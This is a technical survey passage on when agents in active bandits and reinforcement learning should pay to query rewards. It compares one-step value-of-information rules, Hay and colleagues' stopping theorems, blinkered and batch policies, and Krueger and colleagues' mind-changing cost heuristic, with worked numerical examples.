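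The two VOI rules did better in the long-Y, where they avoided querying rewards on the stem. The rollout rules used one number for every state and action, so they could not treat the stem differently. In the chain, the approximate rollout rules did better. The VOI agents earned more reward there, but the penalties for their extra queries outweighed the gain. Results in the grid were similar to those in the chain. When the penalty per query was high, never querying did remarkably well in the chain, which Krueger and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the task and the agents' optimistic starting beliefs.

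The VOI agents also made relatively few of their queries in early episodes, when information is most useful. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a computational shortcut rather than to the problem on the two-step route. The agents estimated the value of learning each reward from a single sampled environment. Learning a reward can be useful on average but make no difference in many of the environments an agent might sample.

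This effect can be large, as in the bandit with a safe arm at 0.7. Learning the second arm's true success rate is worth 0.045 per round on average, but it changes the agent's choice only if the rate is above 0.7. An agent that estimates this value from a single draw from its Beta(1,1) belief will therefore get zero 70% of the time.

Drawing more samples would correct this, as Krueger and colleagues suggest, but it would not correct Greedy VOI on the two-step route, where the estimate is zero in every possible draw. Their experiments were also a poor test for complementary rewards. Every route began with an expected total of zero, so at first no route had a lead that an observation would have to overcome to change the agents' choice.

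Krueger and colleagues warn against treating the results as a rigorous evaluation of the algorithms. They tuned the fixed allowances by hand using earlier experiments, which would not usually be possible in a real application. The VOI rules also ignored the reward an agent gives up by going to a state to query it. On the two-step route, they would leave out 0.6 in lost reward.

Later work also considers the steps an agent must take before it can observe a reward. Parisi and colleagues study environments where an agent may have to collect a measuring device or find a human expert before it can see any rewards. Those steps alone reveal nothing about the rewards, so a rule that values each step by what it immediately reveals gives the agent no reason to take them. Kazemipour and colleagues designed an agent for environments where some rewards may never become visible. It explores actions it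 has not tried, but if it still can't see an action's reward after enough attempts, it assumes that reward is the worst possible and stops pursuing the action.

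## When does a one-step rule never query, query too late, or stop correctly?

An agent moving through an environment can decline to query in one state and, a few steps later, reach another where a query is more useful. But in a bandit whose arms never change, an agent that follows a one-step rule either starts querying in the first round or never queries.

### One refusal is permanent

The online knowledge gradient queries when an observation's gain over all later decisions, (n − 1)ν, exceeds the query cost plus the expected immediate reward given up, c + (μ* − μ).

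If the agent refuses to query, its beliefs stay the same and only n changes, falling by one. The agent therefore refuses again in the next round and in every later one. In an endless problem with discounted rewards, the horizon doesn't change either, so the agent faces the same decision forever.

Estimation error can break this pattern. An agent that estimates ν from a few fresh simulations each round may eventually overestimate it and query by chance.

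Schur and colleagues proved that moving the query rounds to the front loses no information, so the Bayes-optimal policy also never resumes querying once it has stopped.

A delay wastes rounds in which the agent could have used the results. In the bandit with a safe arm at 0.7 and 1,000 rounds, the best fixed batch is worth 0.032 per later round, so each round of delay reduces the net gain by 0.032. A delay of 770 rounds removes the batch's whole net gain of 24.8.

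Both arguments hold only if the arms and the fee stay the same, as Krueger and colleagues assume. The agent can query too late only if something changes without the agent paying for it.

### A drifting arm

Suppose a safe arm has a known reward, and a second arm's reward was 1 lower when the agent last saw it. Since then, the second arm's reward has moved up or down at random each round, which adds 0.04 per round to the variance of the agent's belief about it. To query, the agent plays the second arm and sees its current reward exactly, and a fee of 0.05 is subtracted from what it earns. The agent expects to earn 1 less from that arm than from the safe one, so querying lowers its expected reward for that round by 1.05.

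After t rounds, the agent's belief about the second arm is Gaussian, with a mean 1 below the safe arm and a standard deviation s = 0.2√t. By the Gaussian formula, a query then adds s·φ(1/s) − Φ(−1/s) to the expected reward of each later decision. The gain is the same for each decision because the drift has no preferred direction, so the agent expects the value it observes to persist.

| Rounds since last seen | Chance that the second arm is now better | Gain from a query, next decision only | Gain over ten later decisions |
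|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 18% | 0.107 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 31% | 0.396 | 3.96 |
| 200 | 36% | 0.698 | 6.98 |
| 353 | 40% | 1.052 | 10.52 |

An agent first finds a query worth 1.05 at step 353 if it counts only the next decision, and at step 30 if it counts ten later decisions.

Suppose the agent that waits until step 353 made one extra query at step 30. It could use the result from step 31 to step 352, gaining 0.107 on each of 322 decisions, or about 34.6 in total. The extra query costs 1.05. Both versions of the agent play and observe the second arm at step 353, so they have the same information from then on. Waiting therefore loses the agent about 33.5.

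If the agent could make only one query in 1,000 rounds, it would do best to wait until about step 400, for a net gain of about 686, compared with 103 at step 30. A reading is worth more once the arm has had time to move. A one-step rule compares querying now with never querying, so it can't show whether a later query would be better.

In this example, leaving out later decisions delays the query, but leaving out later observations can also delay it. Suppose the safe arm gives a reward of 0.6, the agent has a Beta(5,5) belief about another arm, and it lets old evidence fade by 1% per round because the arm may be changing. From the start, three successes in a row could change its choice, and from round 23, two could. A single success couldn't until round 92, so a one-step rule gives a query zero value until then, whatever the horizon.

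### Free information and changing fees

Free information can also restart an agent that has stopped querying. In the 0.7 bandit, suppose another clinic publishes one result for the second arm after 400 rounds. If it is a success, the arm's mean rises to 2/3 and the next observation is worth about 20 over the remaining rounds, so the agent starts querying, 400 rounds late. The delay alone loses about 13 compared with buying the batch of six at the start. If the result is a failure, the agent would need four straight successes to prefer the second arm, so it still doesn't query.

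But an agent that knows a free result is coming may be right to wait for it. The free result replaces one of the six tests the agent would otherwise buy, which saves 1.2, while each round of waiting loses 0.032. Waiting and then buying five tests is better than buying six immediately if the free result arrives within 38 rounds.

In environments with states, an agent can observe transitions without querying, and learning them can be a good reason to delay. In Late Fork, for example, an agent that doesn't know the map could walk through it once without querying, find out which steps every route shares, and query only at the fork.

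The query fee can also vary. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a person on call could set it according to the situation. Suppose the safe arm pays 0.6, there are 100 rounds, and the fee is 5 for the first 40 rounds and 1 afterwards. At the start, one observation is worth 3.3 and costs 5.1, so the agent doesn't query. In round 41, an observation is worth about 2.0 and costs 1.1, so it queries. Waiting is correct here because every plan that pays the higher fee does worse.

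A one-step rule can also make the agent pay too early. With 1,000 rounds left, one observation in the 0.6 case is worth 33.3, so the agent would pay a fee of 3 even if it knew the fee would drop to 1 in the next round. Waiting would reduce the observation's value by 0.033 but save 2 on the fee.

### When waiting is right

Suppose a clinic's usual supplier will fail with probability 0.2, and the clinic will need to know how well a backup treatment works only in that case. An answer costs 1 and is worth 10 if the supplier fails. If the clinic asks now, it pays 1 for certain and gains 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 on average. If it waits and asks only when the supplier fails, it pays 1 with probability 0.2 and gains 0.2 × (10 − 1) = 1.8 on average.

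A one-step rule recommends asking immediately because a gain of 1 is better than nothing. The clinic does better by waiting if it can still ask after the supplier fails and get the answer in time. Waiting would still be better if the price rose later, as long as it stayed below 5. If the clinic might find nobody available to answer, waiting would be better as long as the chance of getting an answer was above 5/9.

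In active reinforcement learning, the agent often can't postpone a query, because it can see only the reward of the action it has just taken. If an early reward reveals which way to turn two steps later, an agent that waits until the turn to query can no longer see that reward.

### Adding up the one-step values

Hay and colleagues prove, mainly through two theorems, when it is safe to stop as a one-step rule prescribes. Their program makes a single choice after sampling, while an agent that queries rewards makes many later choices and also earns a reward from each test, but the same bookkeeping covers both settings.

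Keep a running account of what the agent has earned so far, minus fees, plus the number of rounds left times its best posterior mean. This is the total it would expect if it stopped querying now. Each round changes the expected account in one of three ways:

- An unpaid play of the best-looking arm leaves it unchanged.
- An unpaid play of any other arm lowers it by the difference in means.
- A paid query changes it by (n − 1)ν − c − (μ* − μ), which is the query's one-step net value.

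When no rounds are left, the account equals the agent's actual total. So if the agent plays the best-looking arm whenever it doesn't query, a plan's expected gain over never querying is the expected sum of the one-step net values of its queries.

In the 0.7 bandit, the first query has a one-step net value of −1.2. It returns a success with probability 1/2, and a second query then has a one-step net value of 32.2. A plan that makes the second query only after a success therefore gains −1.2 + 32.2/2, or about 14.9.

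**If the one-step rule continues, so does the optimal policy.** This is Theorem 7 of Hay and colleagues, and it follows from the lower bound on the value of querying, because making one worthwhile query and then stopping is already better than never querying. The optimal policy may start with a different observation. In a bandit with fixed arms and a fixed fee, it also makes that observation now, because it does all its querying at the start. If the arms drift or the fee changes, the argument shows only that the agent should query at some point.

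**If the one-step rule would stop in every state reachable from the current one, stopping is optimal.** This is Theorem 9. Hay and colleagues call a set of states closed if no action or result leads out of it. If the rule would stop everywhere in a closed set, every query a plan could make there has a one-step net value of zero or less. The sum of these values can't be positive, so no plan beats stopping.

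The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* reaches the same conclusion by working backwards from the end. When only one more observation is possible, the one-step calculation is exact, so if it favors stopping, stopping is right. When two are possible, the agent knows it would stop after the first, which makes that observation effectively the last, and the calculation is exact again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the present.

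For reward queries, the state has to include the number of rounds left as well as the agent's beliefs. *Optimal selling time with evolving private information* (2021) gives a version of the theorem for such states, with a separate stopping region for each date. It requires that an agent who waits in one date's region always ends up in the next date's region.

"Reachable" also has to include everything that can happen without a query. At step 1, an agent with the drifting arm would refuse to query, but if it does nothing it will reach a state in which it would query, so Theorem 9 doesn't justify its refusal. Similarly, an agent in an environment with states must check every state it can reach. If information about the rewards may arrive without a query, the value of stopping has to include the value of that information, since the agent will go on learning after its last query.

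### How long a refusal stays right

For some cases of the 0.6 and 0.7 bandits, the upper and lower bounds on the value of querying couldn't show whether refusing was right. Theorem 9 settles some of them. The table gives the largest number of later rounds for which each method supports refusing the first query, with a fee of 1 and a Beta(1,1) belief about the second arm.

| Method | Safe arm pays 0.6 | Safe arm pays 0.7 |
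|---|---|---|
| Perfect information would not cover the price of one test | 13 | 26 |
| The one-step rule would refuse in every reachable state | 28 | 32 |
| Calculating the best plan in full | 32 | 83 |
| The one-step rule itself | 33 | no limit |

In the 0.6 case, Theorem 9 stops applying at 29 later rounds because of the state reached after two successes and one failure. The second arm's mean is then exactly 0.6, and one more observation is worth 0.04 per later round. Over the 26 later rounds that remain, that comes to 1.04, just above the fee.

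The one-step rule gets this first decision wrong only with exactly 33 later rounds, where its calculation gives zero but the best plan gains 0.03. In the 0.7 case, it is right up to 83 later rounds and wrong from 84 onwards. At 84, the best plan is to query once, query again only after a success, and query a third time only after two successes.

Theorem 9 can also fail to confirm a correct refusal. With a Beta(10,10) belief, a safe arm at 0.7 and 1,000 rounds, even perfect information would gain the agent slightly less than it loses by making one query, so refusing is right. But after 13 successes in a row, which have a chance of about 1 in 700, the one-step rule would recommend a fourteenth query, and that one state is enough to violate the theorem's condition. An agent therefore benefits from trying both the perfect-information test and Theorem 9, since either can succeed where the other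 fails.

### A limit on the number of samples

Hay and colleagues also bound the average number of samples an optimal program takes. The program can't expect to gain more than the value of perfect information, and its expected sampling cost won't exceed its expected gain. This average is therefore at most the value of perfect information divided by c. In the 0.7 bandit, the same argument gives an average of at most 45 queries, which is the full allowance under Krueger and colleagues' formula.

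If one option has a known value, λ, and the other starts with a Beta(1,1) belief, there is also a limit that holds however the results turn out. Theorem 10 states that the optimal policy takes at most λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 samples, rounded up to a whole number (or none if the result is negative). The proof has three steps:

1. After n samples, the unknown option has a belief of weight n + 2 and some mean μ. If μ is at or below λ, only a success could change the choice. One more sample is then worth at most μ times the amount by which a success would lift the mean above λ. This grows with μ, so it is largest when μ equals λ, where it is λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3). If μ is above λ, the same reasoning about a failure gives the same maximum.
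2. Once λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3) is no greater than c, the one-step rule stops whatever the results have been.
3. More samples can only increase n, so the program never leaves this region. By Theorem 9, stopping is optimal. (The published proof cites Theorem 7 at this point, but the step needs Theorem 9.)

With λ = 0.7 and c = 0.01, the limit is 18 samples. This leaves only 190 possible combinations of successes and failures, so the program can calculate the optimal policy exactly.

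In an active bandit, the one-step gain must also be multiplied by the number of later rounds. With 1,000 rounds in total, the agent has certainly finished querying after t observations once (999 − t) × λ(1 − λ)/(t + 3) is at most c. For λ = 0.7 and c = 1, this gives a loose limit of 171 queries, which holds for any sequence of results.

The limit exists because a Beta belief becomes harder to change as evidence accumulates. Hay and colleagues give an example of a belief that stays equally easy to change. One option succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, with both rates equally likely at first. Each success of the second option doubles the odds that its rate is 2/3, and each failure halves them, so the belief depends only on the difference between the number of successes and failures.

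When successes and failures are level, one sample is worth 1/36. When either leads by one, one sample is worth zero, because at best it would make the two options equal. The one-step rule therefore stops after its first sample. But from a lead of one, the next result may bring the count back to level, where the rule would sample again, so Theorem 9 doesn't apply. Taking one more sample, and a second only if the first brings the count back to level, is worth its cost whenever c is below 1/117. For low enough costs, the optimal program samples again every time the count returns to level. From level, the count returns there after two samples with probability 4/9 (Hay and colleagues give 1/3), so there is no limit on how long the program might continue.

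### The monotone case

Theorem 9 belongs to the theory of optimal stopping, a much older part of statistics. In *A Martingale System Theorem and Applications*, Chow and Robbins (1961) defined the "monotone case" as one where the one-step rule's condition for stopping, once met, stays met at every later stage, whatever is observed. They proved that the one-step rule is then optimal under certain technical conditions. *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (2026) still describes this result as a cornerstone of the theory. Theorem 9 requires less, because the stopping condition has to stay met only from the agent's present state onwards.

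Christensen and Irle (2017), in *An Elementary Method for the Explicit Solution of Multidimensional Optimal Stopping Problems*, give an easily checked condition: the one-step net gain never increases from one stage to the next. Their proof splits the payoff into a part that averages zero and a running sum of one-step gains, much like the account above. They also point out that in the monotone case the same rule is optimal for every horizon. This doesn't extend to active bandits, where the value of each observation depends on how many rounds are left.

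Chow and Robbins's main example is like selling a house. Offers arrive one at a time, each costs something to obtain, and the seller can go back to the best offer so far. If offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the best so far is m, another offer improves on it by (1 − m)²/2 on average. If each offer costs 0.02 to obtain, the seller should accept any offer of at least 0.8. The problem is monotone because the best offer so far never falls, so the expected improvement from another offer never rises.

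Chow and Robbins also assume that the cost of the next offer never falls. Suppose instead that a seller holding an offer of 0.85 must pay 0.02 for the next offer but only 0.001 for each one after that. The next offer would add only 0.011 on average, so a seller following a one-step rule would accept 0.85. A seller who pays the 0.02 and then waits for an offer of at least about 0.955 averages 0.936 after costs.

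If earlier offers expire, the problem isn't monotone either. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* explains that a seller might be ready to accept a very high offer, but will want to continue if they let it go and the next one is low.

Reward queries fail the condition in a similar way, because a result can make the next observation more valuable. In the 0.7 bandit, a success raises the value of one more observation from zero to 0.033 per later round. In the 0.6 bandit with few rounds left, the value can still rise after some results, but never enough to cover the fee.

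In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) describe the one-step rule as optimal when each computation improves the decision by less than the previous one. They tested it on a program that could make up to 29 observations before predicting one of two outcomes, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. Starting from a uniform belief, the one-step rule takes a single observation and stops, because a second could at best produce a tie between the two outcomes. Callaway and colleagues also trained a policy that scored 6.78% to 35.8% higher than the one-step rule wherever the optimal policy took more than one observation.

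But their condition has to hold after every possible sequence of results, not just on average. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* has an example that shows why. Suppose a safety office is estimating the monthly rate of a rare accident and expects about one accident in 100 months. Its loss is the square of its error, plus 0.000001 for each month of observation. On average, each extra month reduces the expected error by less than the one before. The one-step rule stops at once, and so does a rule that looks two months ahead. Committing to any fixed number of months would not lower the expected loss either.

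But an accident in the first month would nearly double the variance of the office's belief, which would make further observation worthwhile. The office does better to watch for one month and, if there is an accident, for 40 more. The chance of an accident in that first month is only about 1 in 100, but that is enough to make the first month of observation worthwhile.

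## Can a rule look past one observation without planning everything?

A one-step rule fails when an observation is useful only in combination with later ones. Planning every possible sequence of queries is usually infeasible with several arms, but an agent can account for later observations without doing so. Some rules that need less computation calculate the gain from a limited set of plans, and others scale down the value of perfect information.

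### Choosing the batch with the best average

The simplest repair is to calculate the batch value, v(m), for many batch sizes and score each arm by its highest average value per observation:

score = the maximum over m of v(m)/m.

Reyes and Powell recommend this score when one observation is worth little but several are worth a lot. They credit the idea to Frazier and Powell, who called it KG(*). The agent makes one observation of the arm with the highest score, rather than carrying out the whole batch, then updates its beliefs and recalculates.

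In the bandit with a safe arm at 0.7 and a Beta(1,1) belief about the second arm, the average is zero for m = 1 and highest for m = 2 and m = 3. These tie, because 0.0167/2 and 0.025/3 are both about 0.0083 per later round. In an active bandit, the average must also cover the full price of a test, so the agent should query if some m satisfies

(n − m) × v(m)/m > c + (μ* − μ).

With 1,000 rounds and a fee of 1, the left side is about 8.3 for both batch sizes and the right side is 1.2, so either batch justifies the first query.

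For Gaussian rewards, evaluating each batch size takes one use of the Gaussian formula. Krueger and colleagues wrote that they knew of no efficient way to do the multi-step calculation for success-or-failure rewards. But for a batch of m queries on a single arm, the exact sum has only m + 1 terms, so checking every batch size up to 1,000 takes about half a million terms, which a computer can calculate quickly.

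Averaging the gain over observations favours small, quick gains. In the earlier example of two arms with Beta(1,3) and Beta(1,4) beliefs, the second arm is dominated, but its best average is 0.0167, from a single observation, while the first arm's is 0.0100, from two. An agent using KG(*) therefore tests the dominated arm, as it would with the ordinary knowledge gradient. Yet over 1,000 rounds at a fee of 1, the best batch on the first arm yields a net gain of about 31, and the best batch on the second yields about 26.

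### Choosing which batches to consider

Tolpin and Shimony (2009), in *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization*, judge a batch of measurements by its total net value instead of its average. The task is to choose one item from several after paying for noisy measurements. The designer restricts which batches the program may consider. The program then finds the batch with the highest net value, makes one measurement from it and recalculates, stopping when no batch has a positive net value. They also tried carrying out the whole batch before recalculating, but this performed poorly.

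If the program may consider only single measurements, this is the one-step rule. If it may consider every possible batch, the number of batches grows exponentially. Tolpin and Shimony tested two restrictions in between:

- A "blinkered" batch contains any number of measurements of one item.
- An "omni-myopic" batch contains at most one measurement of each item.

In the 0.7 bandit, the best blinkered batch has six observations, which give the highest total net gain. KG(*) uses the average net gain per observation, which is highest at two or three observations. Both rules still agree about whether to query, because a batch's average net gain is positive whenever its total is.

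Evaluating blinkered batches takes longer than evaluating single measurements, by a factor equal to the measurement budget. If net value rises to a single peak as the batch grows, a binary search reduces this factor to roughly the logarithm of the budget.

Tolpin and Shimony first tested the rules in simulations with one known item, one unknown item and up to five measurements. They used 16 combinations of noise and cost and averaged over 100 runs. Blinkered batches had a lower average loss than the one-step rule in 15 combinations and the same loss in the other. The mean reduction was about 0.15 out of a possible 0.5. With four items and ten measurements, the mean reduction was 0.27, although blinkered batches did very slightly worse in two combinations.

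With five items, considering every possible batch worked only slightly better than considering just the blinkered ones, and omni-myopic batches worked only slightly better than single measurements. When the items were independent and the measurements noisy, measuring each item once was not worth the cost, so the omni-myopic program measured nothing and chose an item at random.

The ranking changed when the items' values were related, so that measuring one revealed something about its neighbours. Omni-myopic batches overtook blinkered ones when the dependence between items was roughly half as strong as the measurement accuracy.

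The right restriction therefore depends on which observations are useful in combination. In the 0.7 bandit, the agent needs repeated observations of one arm. On the two-step route, each reward is fixed, so repeating an observation is useless. The agent needs to observe each step once, so an omni-myopic batch captures the value that a blinkered batch misses.

Tolpin and Shimony also used blinkered batches to choose the focus of an imaging machine. In the one data set they describe, the one-step program measured only settings whose values were already fairly well known, and it chose an inferior one. The blinkered program measured other settings and found the best one.

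Their guarantees are weaker than these results. Suppose there is one known and one unknown item, and the blinkered program stops with k measurements left, each costing C. An optimal program could gain at most kC more, because the blinkered program would have continued if all k measurements together were worth more than kC. For five measurements at 0.002 each, the limit is 0.01, which is small enough to be useful. In an active bandit, k is the number of rounds left, so with about 1,000 rounds left and a fee of 1, the limit would be about 1,000, far more than the 45 that perfect information is worth.

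The other guarantee applies when measurements are free and the budget is fixed. If measurements of different items don't reinforce one another, the blinkered program gains at least 1/N of the best possible value, where N is the number of items. With 25 items, the guarantee is only 4% of the best possible value.

### Adding up many different tests

A batch can also consist of different medical tests. Heckerman and colleagues proposed the following procedure:

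1. If any single test is worth more than its cost, run the best one.
2. Otherwise, rank the tests by their one-step net value.
3. Calculate the net value of the first two tests together, then the first three, and so on.
4. If any of these sets has a positive net value, run the top-ranked test and start again.

With n tests, the program has to value only n sets at each stage. Valuing a large set exactly is still slow, because each extra yes-or-no test doubles the number of possible combinations of results.

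Heckerman and colleagues avoid listing the patterns by using the fact that evidence adds up. Each result has a weight,

weight = ln(probability of the result if the patient is sick / probability if the patient is healthy).

The doctor treats if the total weight is above a threshold, which depends on the starting probability and on the harms and benefits of treatment. If the tests are independent once the patient's true condition is known, the total of many weights approximately follows a bell curve whose mean and variance are the sums of the individual means and variances. The doctor can therefore estimate the value of a large set of tests from two bell curves, one for sick patients and one for healthy ones.

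The doctor in the earlier example starts with a 0.6 probability of disease and treats above 0.25. One test that is right 75% of the time cannot change the decision, but two negative results reduce the probability to 1/7, so the doctor would not treat.

| Number of 75% accurate tests | Exact value | Bell-curve approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.113 | 0.105 |
| 10 | 0.333 | 0.345 |

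The bell-curve approximation is close for two tests and for ten, but it gives a single worthless test a positive value. Heckerman and colleagues therefore calculate the value of small sets directly and use the approximation only for large ones.

Their method requires two possible conditions, two actions and tests that are independent or depend on one another in certain simple ways. It can also rank tests poorly. If no test is worth anything alone, the ranking depends only on cost, so ten cheap, irrelevant tests could come before two that are valuable together. The first set to contain both useful tests would then also include the other ten and their cost. Heckerman and colleagues reported no experiments and hoped that others would compare the method with one-step rules.

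### A fixed batch can't stop halfway

All these rules value a batch of observations as if the agent would finish it regardless of the early results. In the 0.7 bandit, an agent that plans to make two observations should usually skip the second if the first is a failure, but the rules still subtract the penalty for the second query when they value the batch.

With fewer rounds, considering only fixed batches makes the agent refuse when it should query. The best plan yields a net gain once 84 rounds follow the first query, but no fixed batch does until 146 rounds follow it. With 145 later rounds, an agent that considers only fixed batches refuses to query and misses the gain of about 1.6 that the best plan would bring.

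Recalculating after each result doesn't fully solve the problem. With 1,000 rounds, an agent using fixed batches makes the first query. If the result is a failure, the second arm's mean falls to 1/3 and no further batch is worth its cost, so the agent stops. Yet a plan to make up to six more observations, stopping at the next failure, would still gain about 0.6, because the agent would usually stop after one observation and avoid the cost of the other five.

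### Planning for one arm at a time

Unlike Tolpin and Shimony's blinkered batches, the blinkered policy of Hay and colleagues can stop after any observation. For each arm, it finds the best plan that observes only that arm, where the choice to continue or stop depends on the results so far. It treats the best of the other arms as having a known reward. It then makes the first observation in the most valuable plan and recalculates, or stops if no plan has positive value.

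For an active bandit with success-or-failure rewards, let V(a,b) be the expected gain from the best such plan when the belief about the arm is Beta(a,b) and its mean is μ. Let g(a,b) be the one-step net value of the next query, including the fee and any lost reward. Then

V(a,b) = max{0, g(a,b) + μV(a + 1,b) + (1 − μ)V(a,b + 1)}.

The zero is the value of stopping. The program works backwards from beliefs at which it would certainly stop. In the 0.7 bandit, g is −1.2 at the start, but V(2,1) is large enough to make the sum positive.

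With one safe arm and one unknown arm, this policy is optimal. Observing the safe arm reveals nothing, so the best plan that queries only the unknown arm is the best plan overall. The agent gains nothing by placing rounds without a query before or between its queries, because by Schur and colleagues' result it can make all its queries first. The number of observations so far then determines how many rounds are left, so the program doesn't need to track both.

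The calculation is manageable because the number of queries is limited. In the 0.7 bandit with 1,000 rounds and a fee of 1, the earlier limit of 171 queries leaves 14,878 possible combinations of successes and failures. With more unknown arms, the program repeats the one-arm calculation for each arm instead of tracking every combination of beliefs about the arms.

Hay and colleagues reduce the work further for a program that makes a single final choice. They solve the one-arm problem in advance for 129 possible values of the safe alternative and interpolate between them. The time needed grows with 1/c² but not with the number of arms.

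The program can't replace this calculation with a fixed score for each arm, because the best arm to observe may depend on a third arm. Hay and colleagues give an example with two uncertain arms and exact observations that cost 0.2 each. The first arm is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and the second 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability. If a third arm is known to be worth 0, the program should observe the first arm. If the third is worth 1, it should observe the second, because a low result would now make it switch to the third. The blinkered policy gets both cases right because it takes the best alternative into account.

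The blinkered policy can miss useful queries when a decision needs information about two arms. Suppose one arm has a fixed reward of either 0.5 or 0.7 and another has a fixed reward of either 0.35 or 0.55, with equal chances, and a single observation reveals an arm's reward exactly. The first arm has the higher expected reward, 0.6 compared with 0.45. Learning about either arm alone can't change the choice, so the blinkered policy makes no queries. But if the agent observes the first arm and finds 0.5, it is worth checking whether the second gives 0.55. Over 1,000 rounds, with a fee of 1 per query, this plan gains about 11 on average.

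The blinkered policy considers more plans than a one-step rule but not all of them, so its value is at least the one-step value and at most the optimal value. It can miss useful queries, but it recommends a query only when a plan justifies it.

Hay and colleagues tested the blinkered policy in the 25-arm experiment in which the one-step rule's loss levelled off. It significantly outperformed every other method they tried across a wide range of sampling costs. UCB1, a standard optimistic bandit method, chose its samples less well even with a good stopping rule. They note that such methods avoid options that look poor, which makes sense when every test earns a real reward but not when the tests are simulations.

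### The mind-changing cost heuristic

A different approach is to ask how much the agent could lose by committing now, then compare that with a rough cost of changing its mind. Krueger and colleagues designed the mind-changing cost heuristic for active bandits on this principle. The agent queries if

c × m̂ < α × (expected regret from committing now).

m̂ is the estimated number of observations needed to bring the second-best arm level with the best one, and the designer sets α. The expected regret is the value of perfect information over all remaining rounds. If the condition holds, a standard bandit algorithm chooses the arm. If not, the agent commits to the leading arm and never queries again.

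For each trailing arm, let T be the number of observations so far and Δ the gap between its estimated mean and the leader's. The formula is

m̂ = the smallest value of 2 × ((T + 1) × Δ)², rounded up, and at least 1.

Krueger and colleagues don't derive the square, but it fits how random deviations accumulate. To raise an average based on T observations by Δ, new results must exceed their expected total by about T × Δ. A random excess of that size typically takes a number of observations proportional to (T × Δ)² to build up.

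In the 0.7 bandit, T is 0 and Δ is 0.2. The formula gives 2 × 0.2² = 0.08, which rounds up to one observation, although two successes are needed. If α is 1, the agent still queries, because committing now has an expected regret of 45 over 1,000 rounds. It would also query with the correct number, since 2 is still far below 45. The one-step rule returns zero because the next result alone can't change the choice, whereas the heuristic accounts for the possibility that the choice is wrong, regardless of how many results it would take to find out.

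The table shows how many rounds must remain after the first query for an agent using each rule to make that query. The fee is 1, the belief about the second arm is Beta(1,1), and α is 1.

| Rule | Safe arm pays 0.6 | Safe arm pays 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Mind-changing cost heuristic | 12 | 22 |
| Blinkered policy (optimal here) | 33 | 84 |
| Fixed batches, including KG(*) | 34 | 146 |
| One-step rule | 34 | never |

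The heuristic starts too early because it assumes that m̂ observations would give the agent perfect information. It also ignores the reward lost during testing. Lowering α helps, but the value needed to start at the correct point varies, from about 0.26 in the 0.7 case to about 0.37 in the 0.6 case.

The estimate m̂ also ignores the strength of the prior. With a Beta(10,10) belief about the second arm, the agent should refuse to query, but T is still 0 and m̂ is still 1. Committing has an expected regret of nearly 1.2 over 1,000 rounds, so the agent queries when α is 1. Counting the prior as 18 earlier observations would raise m̂ to 29 and correct the mistake.

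These errors usually do less harm than a false zero. A mistaken first query wastes little more than one test, because the agent can then stop, while a mistaken refusal may lose the benefit of learning over the whole horizon. The calculation is also very fast and needs no plan for later observations.

Krueger and colleagues compared the heuristic with three other query rules over 10,000 rounds, at fees of 2 and 50. All the agents chose arms with the same algorithm, DMED. The other rules were a several-step knowledge gradient that approximated the beliefs with Gaussian distributions, a rule that queried in round t with probability 1/t, and a rule that stopped querying once DMED was selecting only one arm. Krueger and colleagues say the last two sometimes did badly because they ignored the fee. When the fee is 50, the fees for 200 queries total 10,000, which is the most reward an agent could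 earn in the run.

The heuristic never quite beat the best alternative, but its performance was more consistent as the fee changed. In another test, the fee was 2 and there were six arms, one with a success rate of 0.7, one with 0.5 and four with 0.4. The heuristic had slightly lower average regret than DMED with a stopping time fixed in advance, and its results depended much less on the chosen setting. A fixed stopping time works well only if the designer already knows roughly how hard the arms are to tell apart, whereas the heuristic adjusts as the estimated gaps between the arms change.

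### Stopping without a prior

An agent without a prior can't calculate an expected regret of this kind, but it can still limit what further samples could be worth. Hay and colleagues do this for rewards between 0 and 1. If a trailing arm has n samples so far and its average is Δ below the leader's average X, the value per further sample is at most about

(2(1 − X)/n) × e^(−1.37nΔ²).

The program stops when both this limit and a similar one for the leading arm are below the sampling cost. With a leader at 0.7 and a trailing arm at 0.5, the limit is 0.01 after 20 samples and about 0.000025 after 100. The limit covers batches of any size, so the program doesn't stop merely because one more sample can't change the order of the arms.

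In 2012, Hay and colleagues used the method to choose which simulations a Go program ran before each move. On a 9 × 9 board, the modified program won 64% of games against the standard version when each had 10,000 simulations per move. Part of the gain came from saving unused simulations for later moves. The experiment tested simulated moves rather than paid reward queries, but it showed that a rough limit on a batch's value could improve play even without a prior.

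### Learning how much weight to give each value

Callaway and colleagues let a program learn where the value of an observation lies between its one-step value and the value of perfect information. Their estimate is

w₁ × (one-step value) + w₂ × (value of perfect information about everything) + w₃ × (value of perfect information about the relevant quantities) − w₄ × (cost of one observation).

The first three weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1 and at most the number of observations the program could make, since one observation may lead to others that also cost money. The designer decides which quantities are relevant. For a choice among arms, the only relevant quantity is the success rate of the arm the program would observe. The program tries different weights on simulated problems, keeps those with the highest average score, and then makes whichever observation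 has the highest positive estimate.

In the 0.7 bandit, the one-step value is zero and perfect information is worth 45 over 1,000 rounds. If w₄ is 1 and a test has a full price of 1.2, a total weight of 3% on perfect information is enough to justify the first query. If w₄ is 4.5, the agent needs a weight of just over 12%.

Callaway and colleagues studied how the best weights depend on cost in their two-outcome prediction problem. They first fitted the weights to exact values, without requiring them to add up to 1. At a cost of 0.001 per observation, the best-fitting weights were 0.76 for perfect information, 0.46 for the one-step value and 4.5 for the cost. At a cost of 0.1, they were 0 for perfect information and 1 for the other two, which is the one-step rule.

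After one observation, a second could at best produce a tie, so it is useful only if a third might follow. The second produces a tie with probability 1/3, and the third then raises the expected reward by 0.2. The expected gain from this plan is (0.2 − c)/3 − c, which is positive only when c is below 0.05. At a cost of 0.1, the program should make one observation and stop, so the one-step rule makes the right decision at each step.

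Weights learned in one setting can also misjudge when to query in another. A program that learned its weights at a cost of 0.1 would put no weight on perfect information, and it would never query in the 0.7 bandit.

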